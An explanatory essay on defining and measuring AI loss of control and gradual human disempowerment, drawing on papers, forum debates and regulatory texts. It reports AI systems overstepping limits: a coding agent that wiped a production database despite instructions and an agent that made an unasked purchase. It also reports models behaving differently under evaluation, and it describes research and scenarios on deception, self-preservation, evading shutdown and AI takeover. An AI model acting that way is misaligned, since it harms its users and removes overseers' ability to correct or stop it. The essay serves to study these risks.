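# Can loss of control over AI be defined precisely enough to measure gradual disempowerment?

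## What gradual disempowerment and loss of control mean, and what measuring them requires

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work and decisions that used to need people. It can happen without any AI seizing power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues released in January 2025. A later version appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. "Loss of control" is more common in safety reports and in law, and usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a particular AI system. Both kinds of loss should be noticeable and perhaps measurable, but that depends on what counts as control, and writers on the subject disagree about that.

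### What keeps institutions on people's side

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and governments mostly deliver what people want. They call this alignment, without claiming it is complete or just. They trace it to two kinds of support. Explicit support is what people do on purpose to steer these systems, such as voting, choosing what to buy, boycotting and striking. Implicit support exists because none of these systems has ever run without human labour and thought. An army needs soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even a hateful ideology needs living believers, so one that ruins its believers tends to die out with them.

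They give the example of a cup of coffee, which almost anyone in a rich country can buy because farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest. The buyer has money mainly because they also do paid work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of yearly output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Most demand comes from what people want, and most supply comes from their work. They argue that implicit support is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

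AI could remove the implicit support, and weaken the explicit support along with it, through competition. A firm that lets AI pick suppliers and investments faster than any manager could will gain an advantage over one that keeps managers in charge, and a government that automates its defence or administration will gain an advantage over one that doesn't. This can happen without anyone wanting the overall result. Deliberate steering then becomes less effective, because a strike does little harm when machines can fill the posts, and a boycott does little harm when households account for a shrinking part of spending. Effects in one domain also spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising that make further replacement easier. People would eventually be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes",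 whether they live in comfort with little say (relative disempowerment) or can't meet basic needs (absolute disempowerment).

Most governments today rely heavily on taxes from their citizens, so a finance minister who wants more revenue has a selfish reason to want those citizens educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes, labour and soldiers did much to make states responsive to their populations. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, the profits of the firms running the AI would grow, and the government would shift taxes from wages to those profits. Its revenue might well rise. Elections would continue in the same form, but the government would lose less by ignoring the results, because citizens who stopped working would no longer reduce its revenue and money spent on their schooling would no longer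 come back as tax. If the government then paid them an income out of AI profits, they would depend on a government that could fund itself without them.

The nearest real cases are what political scientists call rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can become more independent of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. This evidence is only suggestive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, so the source of revenue can't by itself determine how much say people have. Every oil state also still needs human police, soldiers and clerks, and an AI-run state might not, so no past state is a full test of the claim.

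David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, summarized its thesis in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He conceded that he has no conclusive argument for why people could not keep collecting a small share of the machines' output forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

### Control over a system and control over outcomes

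Loss of control usually means something narrower than gradual disempowerment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from research papers, governance frameworks and draft legislation. In general, these describe humans losing the ability to manage, direct or intervene in the operation of AI systems. The team found no agreed wording, and left human disempowerment out of their own study because they considered it too uncertain. The loss of control chapter in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, likewise concerns AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control. A footnote distinguishes a "passive" form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control erodes, and refers the reader to a different chapter for part of it.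 So the usual definitions leave out most of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

Control over an AI system is the ability to direct, modify or shut it down. Control over outcomes is people's ability to bring about the states of the world they want, whether or not they command any AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers often blur the two and imply, without showing how, that losing command of AI leads to losing influence over the world. They define being in control in terms of outcomes, as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

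Either kind of control can be lost without the other. In the state that lives on AI profits, citizens may lose their hold on the government even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks and every off switch works. Kulveit and colleagues likewise write that the drift can occur although each system follows its local instructions. Conversely, suppose a program copies itself onto rented servers and nobody manages to shut it down, but it does no harm beyond wasting electricity. People have then lost command of a system, but their wages, votes and harvests have not changed.

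Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts and research journals flooded with AI-generated evidence and fake submissions. Judges and editors then achieve less of what they set out to do, even though no AI is in charge. The obvious measure, a count of incidents in which AI systems disobey, could therefore stay at zero throughout a gradual disempowerment.

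### What a measurement needs

According to the summary of his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That estimate is hard to use until somebody states what would count as doom and how an observer could tell that it was under way.

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sets out four levels that social scientists use to measure abstract concepts. The first is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word. Researchers narrow it to one explicit definition, the second level, and explain what they would expect to observe if the definition applied. The observable quantities they choose as signs are called indicators. Researchers then operationalise the definition by devising instruments for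 observing those signs, such as a survey or a scoring guide. These instruments are the third level, and the measurements they produce are the fourth. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a study of tests for language software, uses the textbook example of temperature, defined as the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a substance. People can't see that average, so they use thermometers, and two different thermometers give two indicators of the same hidden quantity.

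For the state funded by AI profits, the background concept might be people's influence over their government. One possible definition is how much a government loses when it ignores what most citizens want. The share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages could then serve as an indicator, with the published budget accounts as the instrument. Separating these steps shows whether a disagreement is about the definition or the indicator. One economist might regard the citizens of this state as empowered because their incomes have doubled, while another regards them as disempowered because they can no longer make the government change course. Better budget figures won't settle that argument, because the economists disagree about the definition. Figures can help if both accept the definition above but disagree about whether the wage-tax share tracks it.

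*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links low reliability to random error, which makes results vary when the procedure is repeated, and low validity to systematic error, which makes the procedure consistently record something other than the concept. The wage-tax share is reliable, because two accountants with the same books will arrive at the same figure. Its validity as a measure of citizens' influence is much weaker, because the share falls when the population ages or when parliament shifts tax from wages to sales, and neither change necessarily reduces that influence. A panel of historians who judged, law by law, whose wishes had prevailed would come closer to measuring influence, but a second panel might well disagree.

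Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapted validity checks from political science, education and psychology for concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. A measure has content validity if it covers every relevant aspect of the concept. The wage-tax share fails this check because it leaves out elections and military service. A measure has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other measures of the same concept. It has predictive validity if its results forecast related, observable outcomes. For the wage-tax share, one test would be whether governments with a low share go on to pass more laws that most voters oppose.

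Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the harder problem that many of the systems they want to track have no external reference point. We can calibrate a thermometer in melting ice, but no society has gone through the whole process they describe, so there is no known case against which to calibrate a measure of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a similar gap, a lack of empirical methods to detect or measure the aggregate effects of a widespread loss of personal autonomy. Still, as Wallach and colleagues note, social scientists have measured abstract and contested concepts such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. Disagreement about what a term means rules out a single undisputed figure, but it has not stopped people from building measures, testing them and discarding bad ones.

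Measurement doesn't need a unit. Wallach and colleagues mention nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. A nominal scale sorts things into kinds, an ordinal scale ranks them, an interval scale makes equal differences mean equal amounts, and a ratio scale adds a true zero. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and this is useful even though it doesn't show how much harder one mineral is than the next. "Less control than before" is also an ordinal measurement.

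Such a ranking can be quite rigorous. Suppose citizens can force a change of policy today by voting, striking, withholding tax or refusing to serve in the army. If twenty years later they have only some of these means and no new ones, and each remaining means works no better than it did, then they have less control. We can conclude this without deciding how much a strike matters compared with a vote. But if they have lost the strike and gained a binding referendum, neither set of means contains the other, and ranking them requires a judgement about which matters more. The ordering is therefore partial, meaning that it settles some comparisons and leaves others open.

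A ranking shows the direction in which influence is changing, and if somebody marks one level as a threshold, it also shows when a society drops below it. It can't show that influence has halved or that the loss is speeding up, and it can't be used to average a fall in influence over the economy with a rise in influence over culture. The claim that influence is shrinking step by step needs only the direction. Kulveit and colleagues also ask where the tipping points lie, and answering that requires somebody to choose a threshold and defend the choice.

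### Five questions for any definition

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Measuring control this way requires answering five questions.

1. Whose control? Chin and colleagues distinguish individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole, and they stress that one party can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. When tax moves from wages to AI profits, the finance minister may gain the freedom of action that wage earners lose. A measure for "humans" in general would add the two together and might find no change.

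2. Control over what? The answer may be a particular AI system or an outcome, and outcomes differ too. Citizens could lose their grip on the budget and keep it on family law.

3. Compared with what baseline? Last year, the decade before AI, and the world as it would have been without AI all give different answers. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and, as far as he understands it, ended up a little poorer in a country that had become much richer. Against their own past they lost little, and against the country's new wealth they lost a great deal. Chin and colleagues also report the objection that people never had control in the first place and so cannot lose it. That objection has force against a baseline of complete control. It has none against a comparison of more with less.

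4. At what level? Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower, less crucial level need not mean losing it higher up. A woman who cannot follow how an automated office worked out her benefit has lost control of that decision, and she may still help to elect the people who write the rules. It can also go the other way, with plenty of small choices left and the large ones gone.

5. Is the loss recoverable? Kulveit and colleagues fear one that is "effectively irreversible", while Stix and colleagues found that published definitions of loss of control differ on whether people must be unable to regain it. An observer can record today that strikes no longer work. That they will never work again is a forecast, and it needs evidence of its own, above all about whether the means of winning influence back are among the things that people have lost. Voters in the state that lives on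 AI profits could order their government to hire people again, provided that the government still has to obey them.

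## How unclear terms weaken the argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues set out their case as six claims. In their order, and put briefly:

1. People act on large social systems such as governments and economies, and these systems shape the future in turn. At present the systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
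2. Two things keep the systems aligned: people's deliberate steering, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both supports weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward results that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do, which would widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
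6. If many systems drift together, people will probably end up disempowered, and with enough disempowerment they may be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Each claim is fairly easy to accept on its own, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what "influence", "alignment" and "disempowerment" mean. Kulveit and colleagues move between the three terms with little warning to the reader.

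### Influence and satisfaction

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts with influence, meaning that what people do makes a difference to what governments and economies do. Within the first claim, the subject changes to alignment, meaning whether the results suit people, whoever brought them about. Most of the rest is about alignment, but the conclusion returns to influence, because the paper defines disempowered people as those who can't command resources or influence outcomes.

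The argument needs two causal steps to hold. Losing influence must make outcomes worse for people, and bad enough outcomes must make people lose influence. Both are plausible. A government that doesn't need its citizens' work may neglect their schools, and badly schooled citizens are worse at organising against it. But either step could fail, so each needs its own evidence.

In a hypothetical town called Ashby, an AI system runs the waterworks for a private owner. Residents can't vote on it or switch supplier, but for thirty years they get clean, cheap water, so they have alignment without influence. In a second town, Barton, residents have influence because they elect the water board. They keep voting to put off replacing the lead pipes because the work would raise their bills, and their children have lead in their blood. A survey of how satisfied people are with their water and a survey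 of their voting rights would rank the towns in opposite orders.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Ashby has been lucky, since nothing makes the owner keep the water clean for another thirty years. This is a good reply. In their argument, influence matters even when current outcomes are good, because it protects future ones. But this also means that good outcomes today are weak evidence that people are safe, and bad outcomes are weak evidence that they have lost influence.

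Outcomes can also satisfy people because something has changed what they want. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on the paper on the online forum LessWrong, using the example of a choice with one good consequence and one bad one. An AI adviser can change the person's "preferences" by emphasising one consequence or the other. If AI produced most of a society's news, films and companionship, people might gradually come to want whatever the economy was already doing. By the standard in the first claim, alignment would then improve as people lost their influence.

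### Which kind of disempowerment would be a catastrophe

The word "existential" covers more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Adam Bales quotes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, includes events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential for desirable development.

Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet basic needs, would fit that definition with little dispute, but it is harder to show that it would happen. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued on the forum that keeping people alive would be cheap. He estimated that feeding everyone now costs about 1% of world output, which would fall to about 0.1% if AI multiplied output tenfold and food cost the same. The person he was debating replied that food is a low bar, that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take nearly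 all of today's output, and that a company or country without such costs might outcompete one that paid them. Greenblatt's estimate suggests that the world could probably afford to feed everyone, but somebody would still have to choose to pay, and people without influence couldn't make them.

Relative disempowerment, in which people live at least as well as before but have a shrinking share of influence, is much more plausible but also much harder to call a catastrophe. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which people have no say. He doesn't decide whether this amounts to disempowerment. He asks whether the AI civilisation would be morally desirable, and whether morality is insatiable, so that it matters greatly what happens to the other resources. He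 adds that if the AI systems had moral status, their dominance might be just once they existed, though that would be no reason to create them.

Relative disempowerment is existential, then, only if it also lasts and whoever holds the larger share does far worse with it than people would have done. Kulveit and colleagues do worry that the loss would be irreversible, but none of the six claims compares that future with one in which people keep the larger share. A reader may accept the argument because losing influence while living comfortably seems likely, and then be alarmed by it because starvation is terrible, without noticing that these are different outcomes with different probabilities.

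### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales draws finer distinctions. He writes about AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and sets aside the slower route, in which the world becomes too complex for people to shape. His distinctions are useful for both routes.

Bales distinguishes two senses of power. Power-over is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. It isn't always bad for someone to have power over you. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and the coach is trying to help them, so nobody has disempowered them. Bales calls power over people domination when it is illegitimate, for example when the holder could use it against their interests without having to answer to them. On the account he draws from the philosopher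 Philip Pettit, domination requires only the ability to use power in this way, even if nobody ever does.

Incapacitation is a loss of power-to, the ability to build a decent daily life with food, shelter, relationships and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss, as a species, of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity is not disenfranchised in this sense under a human dictator, because a human still makes those decisions.

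In a state that lives on AI profits and pays its citizens an income, whether people are "disempowered" depends on what the word means. The citizens are dominated if the ministers could stop the payments without consequences for themselves. They aren't incapacitated as long as the money arrives and buys what they need. Humanity isn't disenfranchised as long as the ministers really make the decisions, although nearly everybody in the country has lost their say. Unless the term is defined, more facts about the country can't settle whether its people are disempowered.

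Bales also notes that people don't necessarily lose power when AI gains it. One party's gain is the other's loss when power means domination, but not when it means power-to. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do more, and the patients may be able to do more too. In the arguments Bales examines, the power that AI systems might seek is power-to, so anyone making those arguments has to explain how AI's gain would become people's loss. The same explanation is needed for gradual disempowerment, because the share of decisions that AI makes can rise from 10% to 90% while people become able to do more than before.

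Bales finds two ways to close the gap. AI systems with power-to might use it to gain power over people, either to direct their labour or to stop them interfering. Or the systems might take resources that people need. In both cases the outcome depends on the systems' goals. A stock-trading program told to advise on one trade within the next minute needs few resources. A program told to make money, with more always better and no end date, might seek every resource it could get. Bales argues that mass incapacitation or disenfranchisement becomes plausible if systems have open-ended goals like this and can take nearly all resources.

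AI control over people's labour also requires the systems' power to fall within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. Systems that are too weak can't overpower people, while much stronger systems may have no reason to, because they may gain nothing from human work and have nothing to fear from human anger. Even inside the zone, trade might serve AI systems better than force. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong AI power, that existing arguments for expecting such power are speculative, and that the question remains unsettled.

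This counts against a sudden takeover more than against a gradual loss. In his notes, Bales allows that many systems with modest goals could together do what no single one aims at, as a plague of locusts strips a field though each insect eats little. He leaves this possibility out because it would need its own paper, but Kulveit and colleagues describe something very close to it. Their argument doesn't need a single insatiable machine, though it does need AI good enough to replace people almost everywhere, which is also a strong assumption. They also need to show that the systems' modest demands would together deprive people, when they might equally lead to cheap goods.

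### One phrase for several claims

Greenblatt, who takes the risk seriously, asked people in his post *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment* to stop using the phrase "gradual disempowerment" and say what they meant. He worried that writers often meant any "scenario in which humans are disempowered gradually over time", while many readers would take them to mean the specific argument of the 2025 paper. He suggested "disempowerment which is gradual" for the wider idea.

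Another user doubted that this would help. Readers may take "gradual" to mean more than ten years when the writer had five in mind, or "disempowerment" to mean complete disempowerment when the writer meant significant. Every clarification invites another, so some clarifying has to wait until a misunderstanding shows up. People might even turn "disempowerment which is gradual" back into the familiar phrase. Greenblatt agreed that communication is never perfect, but thought the possible misunderstandings here were especially large. He particularly feared that people with different beliefs would use the same words and conclude that a broad consensus existed.

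Both have a point, and which one matters more depends on the setting. Two people in conversation can clear up a misunderstanding by asking. Someone polling researchers on whether gradual disempowerment is likely can't do that, and would end up combining answers to different questions.

Even people who have read the paper use "gradual disempowerment" to mean very different things. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay on the paper, uses it for a process after which AIs control the future and people are unlikely to survive for long. A reader commenting on a LessWrong copy of the essay called gradual disempowerment a problem but not really an existential threat by itself. The essayist and the commenter disagree about the facts, but they may also be picturing different outcomes.

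About a year after the paper came out, one of its co-authors listed *Ten different ways of thinking about Gradual Disempowerment* and admitted that the concept and the argument that it could be catastrophic were "somewhat jumbled together", both in the public discussion and in the co-author's own mind. The entry closest to the paper is that companies and governments don't intrinsically care about people. Another is that AI is the next step in evolution, and whoever hands over the most power to it outcompetes the rest. Another is that standardised procedures and targets already limit human judgement, and could continue to do so with quite stupid AI. The last is deskilling, where people who defer to AI stop being able to think for themselves. The co-author doesn't fully accept this last idea or see how it leads to total disempowerment.

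These readings call for different evidence. If the problem is deskilling, tests of people's abilities should show it. If the problem is standardisation, it began decades before ChatGPT, so a study with a 2022 baseline would miss much of it. If the problem is that companies stop needing workers, people could lose their influence without losing any skills.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a different complaint. He predicted on the forum that people would misuse the idea of gradual disempowerment as they had misused the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose disaster scenarios were less dramatic than a robot uprising. In Ngo's view, Christiano's work gave intellectual cover to "AI safety" projects, especially inside AI companies, that weren't trying to deal with much more powerful systems. He thought people uncomfortable with the idea of AI takeover could talk about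 gradual disempowerment instead and still consider themselves part of the safety camp. He planned to avoid the term himself.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that this didn't match their experience, and that the idea is convenient for hardly anybody. They said that people who expect AI to kill everyone soon, people who want a responsible company to win the race, and people who would like the problem to be a neat technical puzzle all find it a distraction. The co-author also objected to Ngo's preferred headings, such as "understanding power", because these describe an area of study, while gradual disempowerment is a process that might happen. Ngo answered that the idea only has to be more convenient than "AI takeover" to displace it, but said he would keep the term for the specific threat and stop using it as a label for a group of people.

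Another participant feared that the term would attract people whose real interest was AI's present harms, and that political parties would then take opposing sides on it. These are still predictions, and Ngo himself said he mostly wouldn't expect to see the misuse yet, since the people then engaged were largely sincere. The *Ten different ways* post reports that gradual disempowerment appeals more than rogue AI to people outside safety circles. That appeal would make misuse easier, but the idea would also have it if it were simply good.

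### Whether solving alignment would remove the problem

The longest dispute is about whether gradual disempowerment could happen if AI systems did what their users wanted. Greenblatt, commenting on the post in which Kulveit and colleagues announced the paper, doubted that it could if alignment added little cost. In the exchange that followed, he argued that people could ask their AIs where an arrangement was heading and avoid any that would leave nobody in charge. He added that this wouldn't require cooperation, only self-interest, because shareholders and board members want to keep their power and will vote for whatever keeps it.

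A co-author answered with a model of two rival teams, each made up of people and AI. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in team B ask for the same thing, on condition that they stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The co-author predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in control.

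Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive and why B should be any weaker. If alignment is solved, the condition barely weakens B, because B's AI can compete exactly as A's does, ask its people only how to use the winnings in the long run, and keep them alive with a tiny fraction of its resources.

Greenblatt then worked out the case where alignment isn't solved. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and B spends one month making its AI safe. B now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a 1 in 3 chance. If the month's work succeeds half the time, B's people have a 1 in 6 chance of winning and keeping control, compared with 1 in 2 if B's AI had been safe without extra work. That's a large drop, but Greenblatt would attribute it to misaligned AI rather than to the process the paper describes.

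He suspected that they really disagreed about whether safety requires a sacrifice once or repeatedly. The co-author had already pointed out that an obedient AI might offer to build a successor that would win the race and had a 90% chance of being aligned. The user might well say yes. Accepting one such offer carries a 10% risk of misalignment. If users accept a similar offer with every generation of AI, the chance that every successor is aligned falls below half by the seventh. They can stop taking this risk if the early systems can make their successors reliably safe.

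An AI can also obey its user while endangering everyone else. *Ten different ways* compares AI to a button that pays $1,000,000 but has a 1% chance of destroying the world with each press. An AI that pressed it on request would be doing what its owner wanted. One reader argued that if AIs pressed such buttons for their own reasons, people would call it a safety problem and try to take away the AIs' power. That suggests making people wiser, which is a different goal from keeping them in charge.

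Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "humans". A commenter on the original post accepted that society serves people partly because it relies on their labour, but expected power to become concentrated. AI-run companies would still have shareholders, who would get most of the profits and spend them as they liked. The commenter asked for one concrete story, plausible at each step, that ends with AIs in power and pursuing things that no human endorses. A co-author replied that the link between gradual disempowerment and takeover needed a fuller explanation. The commenter's argument relied, among other conditions, on AIs lacking rights of their own, and the co-author expected that condition to matter most and to start to fail first.

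*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the same objection at greater length. It argues that if AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are people, and if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. A few dozen people would run the leading states and AI companies. They could get truthful advice and would have a strong incentive to make a deal before they all lost control. The author guesses that a future in which alignment is solved and everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

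But the essay also contains something close to the story the commenter wanted. In it, about twenty leading companies, in several rival blocs, sell AIs that are slightly misaligned and don't seek power. Customers come to think it's fine for an AI to pursue its own ends some of the time, even ends the customers themselves consider worthless. They support rights for AIs and lose interest in what happens twenty years ahead. Most of them choose assistants that play down the danger. Careful investors keep some control, but they are a shrinking minority, and humanity's share of resources shrinks too.

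According to the essay, the argument's weak point is that the AIs must remain slightly misaligned for years while millions of them work on alignment. They might solve alignment, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which brings back the ordinary takeover scenario. Slight misalignment may therefore not last, though nobody has shown that it wouldn't.

### A more exact version

The disputes leave an argument that is narrower than the six claims and easier to defend.

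Governments and companies serve most people partly because they depend on those people's work, taxes and military service. If AI can supply the same things more cheaply, competition will push governments and companies to use it, and most people will lose their main leverage over both. Votes, laws and ownership may survive, but it is uncertain whether they would still work without that leverage. The closest evidence comes from oil states, and it is mixed. Where these protections fail, governments and companies will respond less to what most people want, even if some people continue to live well.

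Those who own or command the AI would keep their influence, and probably gain some, unless their systems served them imperfectly or competition forced them to give up decisions they wanted to keep. So the claim that most people would lose influence doesn't depend on AI being misaligned, but the claim that everyone would lose it needs further support. The current support is a few scenarios and a guess about how long imperfect alignment could last.

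If most people lost their influence, that would be serious in itself. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the loss were permanent and either people couldn't secure what they need to live or the future went far worse than it would have if they had kept their influence.

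## Loss of control as losing command of an AI system

Using "loss of control" in its usual legal sense avoids the ambiguities in "influence" and "disempowerment" by narrowing the question to whether people can still direct, correct and stop a particular AI system.

### Why a narrow definition is attractive

Loss of control in this sense concerns a particular AI system, and a regulator can name the system, the company that runs it and the people who can switch it off. Testers can give the system a shutdown command and see whether it obeys. If it keeps running in twelve of a thousand trials, a second laboratory can repeat the test and see whether it also gets about twelve. Neither laboratory has to judge what people want from life or how much a vote matters compared with a strike.

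Lawmakers can also attach duties to a definition like this. The European Union has a voluntary code for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Signatories must also notify the EU's AI Office within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. Such a deadline would be hard to write for a slow decline in citizens' influence, because nobody could say which day it should run from.

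Emergency planners also need a definite trigger for responding. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that the AI industry has no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response, and recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition. Even people who mainly fear gradual disempowerment have a reason to care about command over AI systems, because a society that can't switch its systems off has fewer ways to reverse slow changes it dislikes.

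However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise that they are being evaluated, and some behave differently when they do. Twelve failures in a thousand laboratory runs may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the team rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. No study scored high on the last criterion. Overall, the team called loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality rather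 than a probability. For the most dangerous properties, they doubted that responsible researchers could ever run a realistic enough test. They assessed systems available up to mid-2025, so their verdict doesn't settle much about newer ones.

### Four definitions side by side

The narrow approach needs an agreed definition of lost command, and the official texts don't share one. The term "loss of control" appears in the EU code, the safety report and two American texts. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the same year, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.

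| Text | What has to happen | Capability required | Control or oversight | Must recovery be hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice* | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The code covers only the most capable general-purpose models | Control | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | One or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control | High: evading oversight, carrying out long plans, blocking countermeasures | Control, with evasion of oversight as a means | Yes: extremely costly or impossible |
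| SB 53 | A loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | The law covers the most advanced models | Control, undefined | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Any one of seven kinds of behaviour | None stated | Both | No |

The seven kinds of behaviour in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill include disobeying instructions, working beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals and subverting oversight or shutdown. The last is unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, and on the most natural reading the condition about harm applies only to that kind. If a program told to correct the spelling in a letter also rewrote a paragraph, the bill would then count this as a loss of control, because the program went beyond its intended scope. If the condition applies to all seven kinds, almost nothing that has happened so far would count.

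Control and oversight often go together, but people can lose one without the other. Engineers who watch a system ignore their command to stop have oversight without control. Engineers who no longer read a system's logs, although it would still halt on command, have control without oversight. RAND researchers, whose wording Stix and colleagues quote, define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an AI system. An inspector using that definition would look at how people supervise the system, while one using the EU definition would look at whether commands take effect.

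The largest disagreement is about recovery. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues objected that this left it unclear whether a case where recovery was hard but possible would count as loss of control. The 2026 edition includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement of research aims, keeps the 2025 wording, so an observer would have to prove that no clear path exists. In the EU code, difficulty of reversal is only one of several features that can contribute to a risk being systemic.

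These definitions give different results for the same real incident. Stix and colleagues describe an AI coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This would count as a loss of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the system disobeyed an instruction. It would also count under the EU definition, if read literally, since the user couldn't reliably direct the system. It would not count under the safety report's definition, because nobody had any trouble regaining control.

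Stix and colleagues argue against reading the EU definition so literally. The code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market, but losing one database doesn't have that impact. That reading is sensible, but the code defines a risk that companies must assess in advance, and classifying past events isn't its main purpose. A small failure could still be good evidence of a large risk if the same model also ran a payments network, for example.

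### Apollo's three degrees

Since the definitions disagreed, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research looked at the scenarios described in writing about loss of control. They went through 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome and that fitted at least one of four published definitions. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four of these end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

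The team rated the 12 scenarios on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to prevent the AI system from doing more damage and to halt the damage already under way. They used economic impact as a proxy for each, because studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions suggest that disasters usually cost more when they hurt more people or last longer. For half of the scenarios they used an existing estimate for a similar disaster, and for the other half they made their own rough calculation.

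They converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100 with this formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, the figure used for extinction, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic because the estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and most of them would cluster near zero on a linear scale. Each additional point multiplies the cost by about 1.4. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

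The scores led them to three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause limited harm and are easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. It comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and the team adjusted the figure for inflation. The deleted database belongs here. So does a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
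- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this group. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are maximally severe and permanent. The four extinction scenarios are in this group.

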